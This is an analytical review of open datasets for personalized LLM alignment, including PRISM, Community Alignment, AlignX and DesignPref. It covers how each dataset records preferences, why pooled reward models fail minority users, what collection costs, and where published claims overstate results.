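# Open datasets for personalized alignment: how they are built, how they are used as benchmarks, and what they can measure

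## What a personalized preference dataset records

Personalized alignment means adapting a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to the preferences of the individual who uses it. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual practice of asking people which of several responses is better and training the model to write more responses of the kind they prefer. The judgements come from many people, but the training treats them as if they all came from one. This does little harm where people want the same things, such as correct facts. But when one person wants a long answer and another wants a short one, a single model's answers can only suit one of them or fall somewhere in between.

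To personalize a model, a developer needs data that show who preferred what, and several groups have published such data openly since 2024. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment. Both datasets record how recruited participants judged model responses. AlignX contains 1.3 million examples, mostly from the forum site Reddit. *PersonalLLM* (2024) uses simulated users.

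### The record

RLHF data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response somebody preferred. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends each record to $(x, y_1, y_2, u)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ is the response that the person preferred to $y_2$, and $u$ is whatever the dataset holds about that person. This can include text, such as a self-description or a list of demographic facts, and a user identifier, a code that links all of one person's judgements without naming them. The identifier also gives a model access to the person's past judgements, which are often the most useful information about them. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes these judgements from fixed attributes and interaction history because they are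 direct feedback on what a model wrote.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a made-up user to illustrate how the parts combine. The user has complained that an explanation of quantum computing was too theoretical. The profile mentions an MBA and five years of consulting. In earlier pairs, the user chose practical tips for a trip to Japan over a cultural history of the country. From this, a system should infer that when the user asks about blockchain, they would prefer an explanation about a shared digital notebook to one about cryptographic hashing.

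Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one person may want different things on different occasions. The basic record has no field for the occasion or for the reason behind the choice. Some datasets record more than the choice itself. In PRISM, for example, participants rated responses with a slider, and the software stored its position as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers can turn such scores into pairs by setting the highest-rated response against the lowest, but they cannot recover scores from pairs, because a pair does not record how strongly the person felt.

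### From pairs to a trained model

The usual first step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher the more people would like the response. Nobody supplies these numbers; the data contain only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

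$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until the choices in the dataset come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ over all pairs. The developer then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

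Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. The language model that maximizes a given reward under that penalty has a known form, so the reward of a response can be written in terms of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Substituting this expression into the formula above makes it possible to train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

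Researchers commonly evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred response higher on pairs held out from training. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Two users of opposite taste

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person who chose. A model trained this way on everyone's judgements together is called a pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case in which a pooled model fails. User A prefers a formal response to a casual one, and user B prefers the casual one. Let $d$ be the reward of the formal response minus that of the casual one. A's choice adds $-\log \sigma(d)$ to the training loss and B's adds $-\log \sigma(-d)$. The sum is smallest at $d = 0$, so the model gives both responses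 the same score.

If $d$ is positive, the model predicts A's preference correctly and B's incorrectly; if $d$ is negative, the reverse is true; if $d$ is zero, the model chooses at random. In every case, it scores 50% on the pairs where A and B disagree, and better training, a larger model or more data cannot change this. Overall accuracy may hide this failure. If A and B agree on 80% of pairs, a pooled model can reach 90% accuracy on their joint data while still performing at chance on the other 20%.

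When annotators split into unequal groups, a pooled model's error is larger for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that, where several people judged the same pair, the best-fitting pooled model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the votes. They call this majority voting. The term is exact for the ranking, since the model always ranks the majority's choice first, but a little strong for the probability, which still reflects the minority's votes. With a 70-to-30 split, the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.7. If both groups are certain of their choice, the model is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority does.

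Two annotators, A and B, might each choose between a formal and a casual response on a hundred prompts. If A always picks the formal response and B the casual one, A's record predicts A's next choice. If they swap sides from prompt to prompt without any pattern, it does not. Without identifiers, both cases produce the same file, so no algorithm can tell a pair of steady tastes from noise, and more data of the same kind does not help. Some methods estimate from pooled data how uncertain a reward is, but Lee and colleagues note that one of these methods does not personalize to individual users. A written profile can replace the identifier only as far as it describes the taste in question. If A and B are both forty-year-old teachers from Leeds, a list of demographic facts does not distinguish them.

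Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in HH, an early corpus of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. That is an average of almost 1,500 per person, far more than in current personalization datasets. However, the published version does not separate the comparisons by annotator, so nobody can use it to learn any individual annotator's preferences.

Li and colleagues tested the repair on TL;DR, a corpus of Reddit posts, each with two competing summaries, which does record the ID of the worker who judged them. They took the ten most prolific workers and replaced their real choices with artificial ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced longer summaries for everyone. A version of DPO that learned a small set of parameters for each worker produced long summaries for the seven and empty ones for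 the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. An empty summary is ideal for someone who always prefers the shorter text. The worker ID is therefore enough to recover a preference that is simple, perfectly consistent and known to exist. The experiment can't show whether real workers have such preferences, because it replaced their choices.

### Seen and unseen users

A model can learn individual parameters only for people whose judgements are in the training data. These people are called seen users, and those who appear only at test time are called unseen users. For an unseen user, the model must rely on a profile, a few new judgements, or nothing. When it has nothing, the system of Li and colleagues uses a generic setting, learned by training on every judgement a second time with the user identifier set to zero. The unseen user then gets roughly the same output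 as from a model trained on everyone's pooled judgements.

One way to make a few judgements go further is reward factorization. The model learns a small number of shared reward functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, one perhaps for concision and another for formality, and each user gets a set of weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y).$$

Adding a new user then requires estimating $K$ numbers instead of training a whole reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that five judgements from a new user, simulated by a language model, were enough to beat a pooled reward model.

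Lee and colleagues later ran the same method on simulated users from PersonalLLM, in the setting where tastes differ most, with nine judgements from each unseen user. The method reached 94.4% accuracy on seen users, against 90.3% for the pooled model, which does not use user identity. On unseen users it fell to 81.1%, while the pooled model scored 90.5%. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 95.1% on the same unseen users, so their result for the competing method is not conclusive. It still shows that accuracy on seen users can be a poor guide to accuracy on unseen users.

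The differences are smaller in PRISM, whose users are real people. Across seen and unseen users together, the pooled model scored 60.1% and the new method 61.8%. A user identifier makes personalization possible, but the gain depends on how much people differ and how much of that difference the data capture. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) observes that published comparisons disagree on whether personalized methods beat pooled ones.

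### Four aims that pull apart

Builders of a personalized preference dataset want many users, many judgements from each, real judgements about model responses, and a file that is safe to publish. They need many users because tastes vary and because one person's judgements are usually too few to learn from alone. Xie and colleagues describe how methods address this shortage by using judgements from groups of people with similar preferences, which works only if the dataset contains such people. Builders also need many judgements from each user, some for learning that user's taste and others for testing whether the model has learned it.

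With real judges, recruiting more people and collecting more ratings from each draw on the same budget. PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour, and the task, which began with a survey, took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £15,750 for 27,172 rated exchanges, or 18 per person. Collecting ten times as many from the same people would have taken each of them something like ten hours, at ten times the price, and few would have finished. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. A builder can instead collect many ratings from a few people. The forty TL;DR workers whom Lee and colleagues selected had, on average, more than a thousand test pairs each, but forty people are a small sample of human preferences.

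Kirk and colleagues note that the cost and complexity of collecting feedback push dataset builders towards scraping preferences from sites such as Reddit or simulating people with language models. Scraped data records the preferences of many real people, but they were reacting to other people's posts rather than to model responses. Simulated users can judge any number of model responses and have no privacy to protect, but their preferences are only those the builder gave them.

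Safe publication is the hardest goal to reconcile with the other goals, because a personalized model learns from the link between one person's judgements, and that link could also expose the person. Each further conversation linked to the same person reveals more about them. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues invited people to talk about religion, family and whatever was controversial where they live. They replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they still write that privacy risks remain. A builder can reduce the risk by removing the profiles, the free text or the identifier, but each contains something that personalization needs. Larger datasets are also harder to check, since a team can read through the conversations of a few hundred people before release but hardly those of a million.

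The main open corpora have settled these conflicts in different ways. The medians for PRISM and Community Alignment are those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Corpus | Who judged | Number of users | Judgements per user | Real person behind each user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Recruited participants, who rated replies in live chats | 1,500 | Median 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | 3,603 | Median 67 | Yes |
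| AlignX | No recruited panel; examples mostly from Reddit | No comparable count (1.3 million examples) | No comparable figure | Only indirectly, as authors of forum material |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a weighted mix of ten reward models | As many as the researcher generates | As many as the researcher generates | No |

The freedom described in the last row makes results harder to compare. *PersonalLLM* analysed populations of 1,000 simulated users; *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness between users, generated 100 with 20 samples each; Lee and colleagues generated 2,000. Two accuracies reported "on PersonalLLM" may therefore refer to different sets of users, whose tastes are spread differently.

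The rows with real people show few judgements per person, and an evaluator has to split these between learning and testing. When Lee and colleagues did this for the seen users of PRISM, each person had about nine pairs for learning and nine for testing. With nine test pairs, one judgement changes a person's accuracy by about eleven percentage points.

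## Collecting judgements from recruited people

PRISM's participants spent only part of their 70 minutes judging responses, because they also filled in a survey, thought up their own questions and gave feedback after every conversation. Other teams have divided their annotators' time differently, and how they did so limits what their data can show about individual taste.

### PRISM's protocol

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they drew samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar share. The paper's figure of 75 countries refers to where the 1,500 participants were born, not where they lived.

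Participants completed the survey before interacting with any model. They wrote one short text describing their values and another saying how an AI model should behave, as if drafting its standing instructions. They also used sliders to rate how much various qualities matter in a model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely.

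Each participant then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they live. In each conversation, they typed an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four models drawn from a pool of 21, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software hid the numeric scores so that participants would not anchor new ratings on earlier ones.

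The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. From the second turn onwards, participants rated two responses from that model each time. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Afterwards, participants rated the model on qualities such as how well it wrote, said how much each quality had influenced their choice, and left a comment of about 29 words.

This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Roughly 30,000 of the ratings come from opening turns and 38,000 from later turns (calculated from the published totals). So more than half of PRISM's ratings compare two answers from a single model, and Kirk and colleagues report that such answers are more alike and get closer scores. Turning all the ratings into preference pairs therefore produces many pairs in which neither answer was clearly better.

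PRISM instructed all 21 models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer. Without a limit, people might have rewarded length instead of content, and reading four long answers at every opening turn would have tired them. Even with the limit, extra characters raised a response's score. A preference for long or short answers is one of the most obvious differences between users, but because of the limit, PRISM can measure it only within a range of about 50 words.

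The sample skews towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. The two census-matched samples add to the Western skew. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of such a skew by letting random groups of participants choose one model for everybody. When the groups consisted of 100 white Americans, average satisfaction in the US sample went up, but non-white participants were worse off than when representative groups chose. A personalized model doesn't impose one group's favourite on everyone, but it still learns the range of possible tastes from its training users, so it has trouble recognizing a taste that is missing from the sample.

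### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment through a commercial data-labelling platform in two waves, in the spring and autumn of 2025. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM. In each comparison, the annotator picked the best of four responses. Pairing the chosen response with each of the other three, as Zhang and colleagues do in their own experiments, gives about 700,000 preference pairs, although three pairs from one choice provide less information than three separate choices.

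The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The team asked annotators only for their personal opinions and gave everyone ten practice tasks. Some of these were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the responses to a request for a science essay were an essay, a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The team removed more than 350 people who failed such tests. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, whereas PRISM has explanations only for whole conversations.

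The sample is also skewed by language, gender and age. The instructions were in English, and annotators wrote their reasons in English so that the vendor's staff could check them. Even the Hindi judgements therefore come from people who know some English. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. In response, Zhang and colleagues identify a subset of 2,215 people that is balanced within each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

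Community Alignment is narrower than PRISM in that a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all its responses, so annotators never chose between the styles of models from different developers.

### Several judges for one prompt

In PRISM, each person judged answers to their own questions, which makes it hard to separate a person's taste from the topics they bring up. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers questions about aliens poorly, so men appear to dislike GPT-4. The real data contain milder differences in topic. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did. A user who asks about bereavement and always picks the gentler answer may therefore have the same taste as one who asks about tax and always picks the blunter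 answer.

The remedy is to have several people judge the same responses to the same prompt, so that differences in topic cannot explain differences in their choices. Kirk and colleagues could only approximate this by finding participants who happened to ask the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among participants who asked the same thing, but because each conversation was live, they had not seen the same answers.

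Community Alignment contains 2,582 prompts with fixed sets of responses that at least ten people judged. A personalized model has something to gain on prompts where the judges split evenly, while prompts where they all choose the same response show nothing about individual taste. Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with such overlap between judges. That may be true of chatbot conversations, but research on images has older examples. One is the test set of HPSv2, in which the same ten people judged the images for each of 400 prompts. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on AI-generated graphic design, uses that test set for comparison.

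Overlap requires assigned prompts, because people rarely ask the same question when they choose their own. Community Alignment's annotators worked through assigned prompts first and then wrote their own. Llama generated 1,146 assigned prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. Llama was instructed to avoid politics, mental and physical health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. The dataset therefore lacks overlap on many of the subjects people disagree about most, which PRISM encouraged its participants to raise.

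Another weakness of assigned prompts, which Zhang and colleagues concede about their own survey, is that people might judge answers to their own questions by different criteria. Someone who will never plan a wedding can still say which wedding toast is funnier, but has no stake in the answer. Because free prompts show what people actually want from a model and assigned prompts allow a fair comparison between people, collecting both from the same annotators, as Community Alignment does, is probably the best a builder can do.

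Builders can also use overlap to remove disagreement. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,800 creative-writing preference pairs, each kept only if at least two of three expert annotators leaned the same way. This filter makes sense for a test of writing quality that needs one right answer, but it discards some of the pairs that are most useful for personalization.

Even with ten judges per prompt, a five-to-five split may mean that the judges have steady but different preferences, or that they answered carelessly at random. Only asking the same people again can show which.

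### Negatively correlated sampling

People can only reveal a preference between the options they are shown. Dataset builders usually generate these options by sampling a model several times, with a setting called temperature controlling the randomness, and the responses tend to be similar. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" and sampled four responses. All four began with "Of course!" and asked, in slightly different words, what was on the user's mind. Someone who would rather be told to get back to work can't express that preference by choosing among these responses.

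To measure how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. It used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. Participants chose among responses that the team had hand-picked to represent the two ends of a dimension and a middle position.

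Participants' preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of the 21 models that the team tested fell almost entirely into the secular-rational, self-expression corner, which covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer, so it may exaggerate the distance between people and models. This exclusion doesn't affect the finding that the models' answers lack variety.

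Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since it changes the wording more than the values behind it. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to write all four responses together and tell it that the responses should "represent diverse values". The model can then take earlier responses into account when it writes later ones. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now produced one response that defended taking a break, one that offered to talk through the task, one that suggested starting with five minutes, and one that said life isn't only about productivity.

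Across models, the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. In Community Alignment, the first turn of each conversation offers three responses made this way and one default response. In later turns, all four responses are made this way.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model can learn more from such sets. They took PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. An LLM judge based on GPT-4o played the annotator. For each of the four values in turn, it labelled whichever response expressed that value more. The team trained Llama models on these labels and asked the same judge how often the trained model's answers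 expressed the value better than the untrained model's. A result of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for the smaller Llama model, with eight billion parameters, trained with DPO:

| Value to be learned | Ordinary samples, Llama | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
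| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The labels followed the same rule in all three cases, so the improvement must come from the candidates. Candidates from one model with the right prompt gave better results than candidates from 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The paper's claim of improvement for every method and value is slightly too strong. With ten examples in its prompt instead of training, the small model expressed survival values in 42.8% of comparisons when the examples came from the new candidates and 49.4% when they came from the original PRISM ones. Some gains for the larger model were also small. It reached 55.3% for secular-rational values after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

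The experiment does not show that negatively correlated sampling helps a model learn the tastes of real people, because its annotator was a machine with one fixed rule. That rule concerned values, which the sampling prompt asks Llama to vary, so the method might help less with preferences about humour, detail or layout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the new method is weaker than their evidence against the old one.

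### Would users ever face these choices?

One objection to negatively correlated sampling is that it creates artificial contrasts. Ordinary chatbots don't offer users a choice between a pep talk, a defence of idleness and a five-minute plan. If a company uses a personalized reward model to pick the best of several ordinary samples, the model must distinguish between similar texts, and training on broad contrasts may not prepare it to do so. Exaggerated options can also distort annotators' choices. One of Llama's responses to the procrastination prompt opened with "As someone who values productivity", so the annotator could see which position it represented. Community Alignment prohibited such openings.

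The reply is that models, not users, make the ordinary choices narrow. People who want a religious answer to a question about grief rarely find one among the options. To change what a model writes for them, someone has to show them the alternatives first. The objection is therefore strongest when a reward model only selects among ordinary samples, and much weaker when developers use the data to train the language model itself.

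Researchers could measure how much is lost by training a model on people's choices between contrasting responses, then predicting the same people's choices between ordinary ones. Community Alignment can't be used for this because its annotators never see two ordinary responses to the same prompt. But every opening set includes one default response, so researchers can count how often people prefer it to the manufactured alternatives. PRISM's later turns lack contrasting responses, since they contain only ordinary samples from one model.

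### Small datasets from a single domain

A dataset can also be limited to a few people's judgements of one kind of text. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) contains judgements from 60 readers, who each compared 100 pairs of literary passages. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poetry, an online writing forum and language models. Three readers judged each set of 100 pairs, and their agreement was slight. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.14.

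Chung and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each reader on 90 judgements and report 75.8% accuracy on the remaining ten. A model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%. The comparison favours the personal models by an unknown amount, because the team trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after each round, and kept the round with the best test result. This selection inflates accuracy more when there are fewer test pairs. A model that made new random guesses in every round would score about 74% with ten test pairs, but about 55% with the 200 available for the majority's choices. These calculated figures overstate the effect, since successive rounds of real training resemble one another. The finding that readers agreed little with one another does not depend on how the rounds were selected.

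The readers had also filled in a survey about their reading habits and favourite genres, but their answers did little to predict which passages they chose. PRISM similarly found only a weak correlation between the qualities its participants called important in a survey and those they rewarded in conversation. So although a survey costs less than collecting a hundred judgements, it doesn't replace them.

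*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) had 20 designers each judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 12,000 judgements. Two designers chose the same screen 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model fine-tuned on one designer's judgements predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on the judgements of all 20.

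The full overlap also lets researchers describe a new user in terms of earlier ones. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) show a new user eight pairs and estimate which mixture of the 20 earlier annotators best matches that user's choices. Their paper appears to use the same 12,000 judgements as the earlier one, since every agreement figure matches, but it describes the annotators differently. The earlier paper says that all of them had at least a year of professional experience, while the later one includes students who had taken one introductory course. The judgements are therefore safer evidence of disagreement among people with some design training than of disagreement among professionals.

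Thirteen of the 20 later explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs. They stood by 92.7% of those choices, although this is a weak test of consistency because they could see their earlier answers. Their reasons suggest that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, such as whether they preferred dark or light screens, or wanted simplicity or everything in view.

Both datasets suit the study of whether a model can learn an individual's taste at all, because each covers a single domain and has enough judgements from each person to test this. They don't show how the same people would like a chatbot to answer a medical question, and twenty or sixty people are far too few to show what tastes exist in a population.

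### Ratings, rankings and pairs

The datasets described so far collect judgements in different formats. The simplest is a choice between two texts. Chung and colleagues used it because detailed scales can overload annotators, and because readers who aren't critics may find it hard to say what they like about a passage. Choosing the best of four options, as in Community Alignment, shows that the winner is preferred to each of the other three, but not how those three compare with each other. Ranking all four gives all six pairwise comparisons. *TASTE* uses this format, with five people each ranking four designs. Ranking takes longer, and people may care little about the order of the two options they like least.

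Kirk and colleagues accept two drawbacks in exchange for the extra information in PRISM's ratings. Using a slider takes more thought, which makes each person's ratings noisier, and people may use the scale differently, so that one person's 70 is another's 90. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, cites earlier work that found preference judgements vary less between annotators than ratings do.

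DesignPref shows how differently people can use the same scale. The designers who judged its pairs chose between four labels, from "A much better than B" to "B much better than A". One designer used the two strong labels for only one pair out of 600 (0.17%), while another used them for about 94% of pairs. The gap is more likely to come from different understandings of "much" than from different strengths of opinion. The strong labels still carry some information, since Peng and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and weak ones 66.9%. But researchers have to interpret each person's labels in light of how that person usually uses the scale, which requires many judgements per person.

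For personalization, collecting ratings is worth the extra effort mainly when each annotator gives many of them. Most training methods need only preference pairs, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss does not use the distance between two scores.

### What a million judgements would cost

None of these papers states a total budget, but most give pay and working time. The last column below is calculated from those figures and covers only annotators' pay, not platform fees, rejected work, staff or computing.

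| Dataset | One judgement | Published pay and time | Pay for one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | One rated response | £9 an hour; 70 minutes for about 46 ratings | £230,000 |
| PRISM | One exchange, with two to four rated responses | £9 an hour; 70 minutes for about 18 exchanges | £580,000 |
| LiteraryTaste | One pair of passages | $100 for 100 pairs and a survey | $1,000,000 |
| DesignPref, 2025 paper | One pair of screens | $15.55 an hour; planned time of 90 minutes for 600 pairs | $39,000 |
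| DesignPref, 2026 paper | One pair of screens | $15.55 an hour; 2.5 to 4 hours for 600 pairs | $65,000 to $104,000 |
| Community Alignment | One choice among four responses | $28 to $90 an hour; no time published, so PRISM's 3.9 minutes per exchange | $1.8 million to $5.8 million |

The estimate in the Community Alignment row is the least certain because it uses PRISM's figure of 3.9 minutes. That figure includes the survey, which would make the estimate too high. But Community Alignment's responses had no 50-word limit and its annotators often had to give reasons, which would make the estimate too low.

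The cheapest row is also suspect because its planned 90 minutes for 600 pairs leaves nine seconds for each. Chung and colleagues discarded two readers for spending less than ten seconds on a pair. People take in screens faster than prose, but the 2026 paper's figure of 15 to 24 seconds is more plausible.

Low prices also depend on the task. People can compare two pictures in seconds, whereas a conversation about their own concerns requires them to think of a question, wait for the answers and read them. A million judgements from such conversations would cost between half a million pounds and several million dollars, and would take about 15,000 people at Community Alignment's average of 65 comparisons each. At PRISM's price per exchange, participants' pay alone would be about £750,000 for a corpus with as many examples as AlignX (1.3 million).

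## Reusing forum posts, chat logs and questionnaires

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built most of AlignX, the dataset in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, from Reddit threads. Nobody judged its responses, so they did not have to pay for judgements. The only people they report paying are annotators who checked samples of the finished data. Other teams have reused logs of conversations with chatbots, or answers to personality tests. People wrote this material for their own reasons, and the resulting datasets always lack something a preference record needs, either the judgements themselves or a link between judgements made by the same person.

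Preferences in a dataset can be observed or assigned, and the two look identical in the finished file. An observed preference comes from a person who saw the alternatives and chose between them, as PRISM's participants did. A preference is assigned when the dataset's builder, or a script, decides which response counts as preferred.

### Votes on Reddit

The Reddit text in AlignX comes from ComPRed, a dataset that Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) compiled in *COMPO* to study the preferences of communities. Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, where people reply to a post and vote on each other's replies. Kumar and colleagues turned the votes from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics and gender into preference pairs. Early replies collect more votes because more people see them, so a reply counts as preferred only if it appeared later than the other reply in the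 pair and still received at least twice as many upvotes. The training set has 1,371,271 pairs.

These observed preferences belong to communities rather than individuals. Reddit shows only vote totals, and Kumar and colleagues also discarded the identifiers of everyone who wrote a post or a reply. A model can learn from ComPRed what r/Conservative rewards and r/askliberal doesn't, but it can't learn what any one member prefers. To see how much the community matters, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name. Including the name raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for science (from 66.1% to 66.2%) and by 1.2 points for gender (from 63.3% to 64.5%), with the gains for the other three topics in between.

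*PrefPalette* (2025) uses vote counts from 680 subreddits to build about 6.8 million preference pairs, five times as many as AlignX contains. Reddit can therefore supply millions of real preferences, but only those of groups.

### How AlignX constructs a user

Li, Guan and colleagues wanted data about individual users, but their source had none, so their pipeline takes two replies from a thread and constructs a hypothetical user who would prefer one to the other.

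It describes that user on 90 dimensions. Forty come mainly from psychology and include age group, gender, the Big Five personality traits, and needs such as order and dominance. Seven come from alignment research, such as concern for truthfulness. The other 43 are interest tags from social media, such as parenting, cars and weddings. A preference on each dimension can be positive, negative or neutral.

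Suppose someone on a finance subreddit asks why they never have money left at the end of the month, and three people reply. Ann tells them to log every purchase, set a limit for each category and review the figures on Sundays. Bob jokes that they should try being born rich. Cat says she was in the same position for two years and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves.

A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, now grades every reply on every dimension, with three possible levels. For the traits and interests, the prompt asks what the comment suggests about the person who wrote it, and one permitted answer is that the comment can't show this. Four of the 90 rows might look like this:

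| Dimension | Ann's reply | Bob's reply | Cat's reply | Direction if Ann's reply is preferred to Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | High | Low | Cannot tell | Positive |
| Need for order | Strong | Indifferent | Cannot tell | Positive |
| Need for play | Indifferent | Strong | Cannot tell | Negative |
| Interest in painting | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Neutral |

K-means clustering then sorts the replies into three groups, putting replies with similar grades together. In a long thread each group would hold many replies, but here each holds one. The script randomly draws two groups and one reply from each, and labels the reply from the first group as preferred. Suppose it draws Ann first and then Bob. The last column of the table follows from that order, and every sign in it would be reversed if Bob had been drawn first.

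To give this user a history, the script searches other threads for 16 replies with grades similar to those of Ann's reply. It might find one that recommends a revision timetable to a student and another that lists the causes of a war in date order. It also looks for 16 pairs from other threads in which the preferred reply resembles Ann's and the rejected one resembles Bob's. In a thread about gym routines, for instance, advice to keep a training log might be preferred to a joke, a preference also assigned by an earlier random draw.

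Finally, Qwen takes the question and both replies, with Ann's marked as preferred, and generates a description of a person who would choose that way. The description might be of a careful accountant in her thirties who keeps records of everything, likes finance and has no patience with flippant advice. The user's complete persona consists of the past replies, the past pairs and this description, although a training example doesn't have to include all three.

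Li, Guan and colleagues took the remaining 6.5% of AlignX from existing datasets on safety and general helpfulness so that models trained on AlignX would keep to common standards.

### Who is the user?

No person in this example prefers Ann's reply to Bob's. Nobody needs to have read both, and the forum's members may well have voted Bob's joke to the top of the thread. ComPRed relies on such votes, but the AlignX algorithm takes only the post and its replies as input. Li, Guan and colleagues write that their method works by "designating any response as preferred over another".

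The history doesn't belong to one person either. The pipeline discards usernames and IDs, which ComPRed had already removed, so it can only match replies by their grades, and the 16 past replies may come from 16 different people. Yet the paper's illustration attributes a past reply and a preference to the same "User A", and the text describes personas as drawn from a user's "historical interactions". A reader could easily conclude that AlignX follows individual Redditors over time, which the published algorithm cannot do.

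The pipeline counts two strangers' replies as similar if the cosine between their lists of grades is above 0.6. Each list marks exactly one of three levels on each of 90 dimensions, so the cosine is the share of dimensions on which the two replies received the same grade, and a match requires at least 55. Most Reddit comments have no bearing on painting, weddings or camping, so two replies could match because both are neutral on the same 55 dimensions, even if they differ on all the others. The history must also agree with the assigned preference on at least one dimension where that preference isn't neutral. An appendix adds that the examples must not contradict the preference.

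The "1,000,000 users" in the paper's title are best read as distinct combinations of preference directions. Li, Guan and colleagues count 1,210,986 of these, equal to 92% of the number of examples, and take this as a sign of diversity. But 90 dimensions with three directions each allow $3^{90}$ combinations, about $9 \times 10^{42}$, so even random answers from the grading model would have given almost every example its own combination.

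AlignX also uses grades of what a reply's writer seems to be like to represent what a reader would like to read. Our invented user prefers Ann's reply because Ann seems orderly and the user is supposed to value order. Real people may well prefer writers with the opposite traits to their own. Someone whose finances are in chaos, for example, needs Ann's spreadsheet more than someone who is already orderly.

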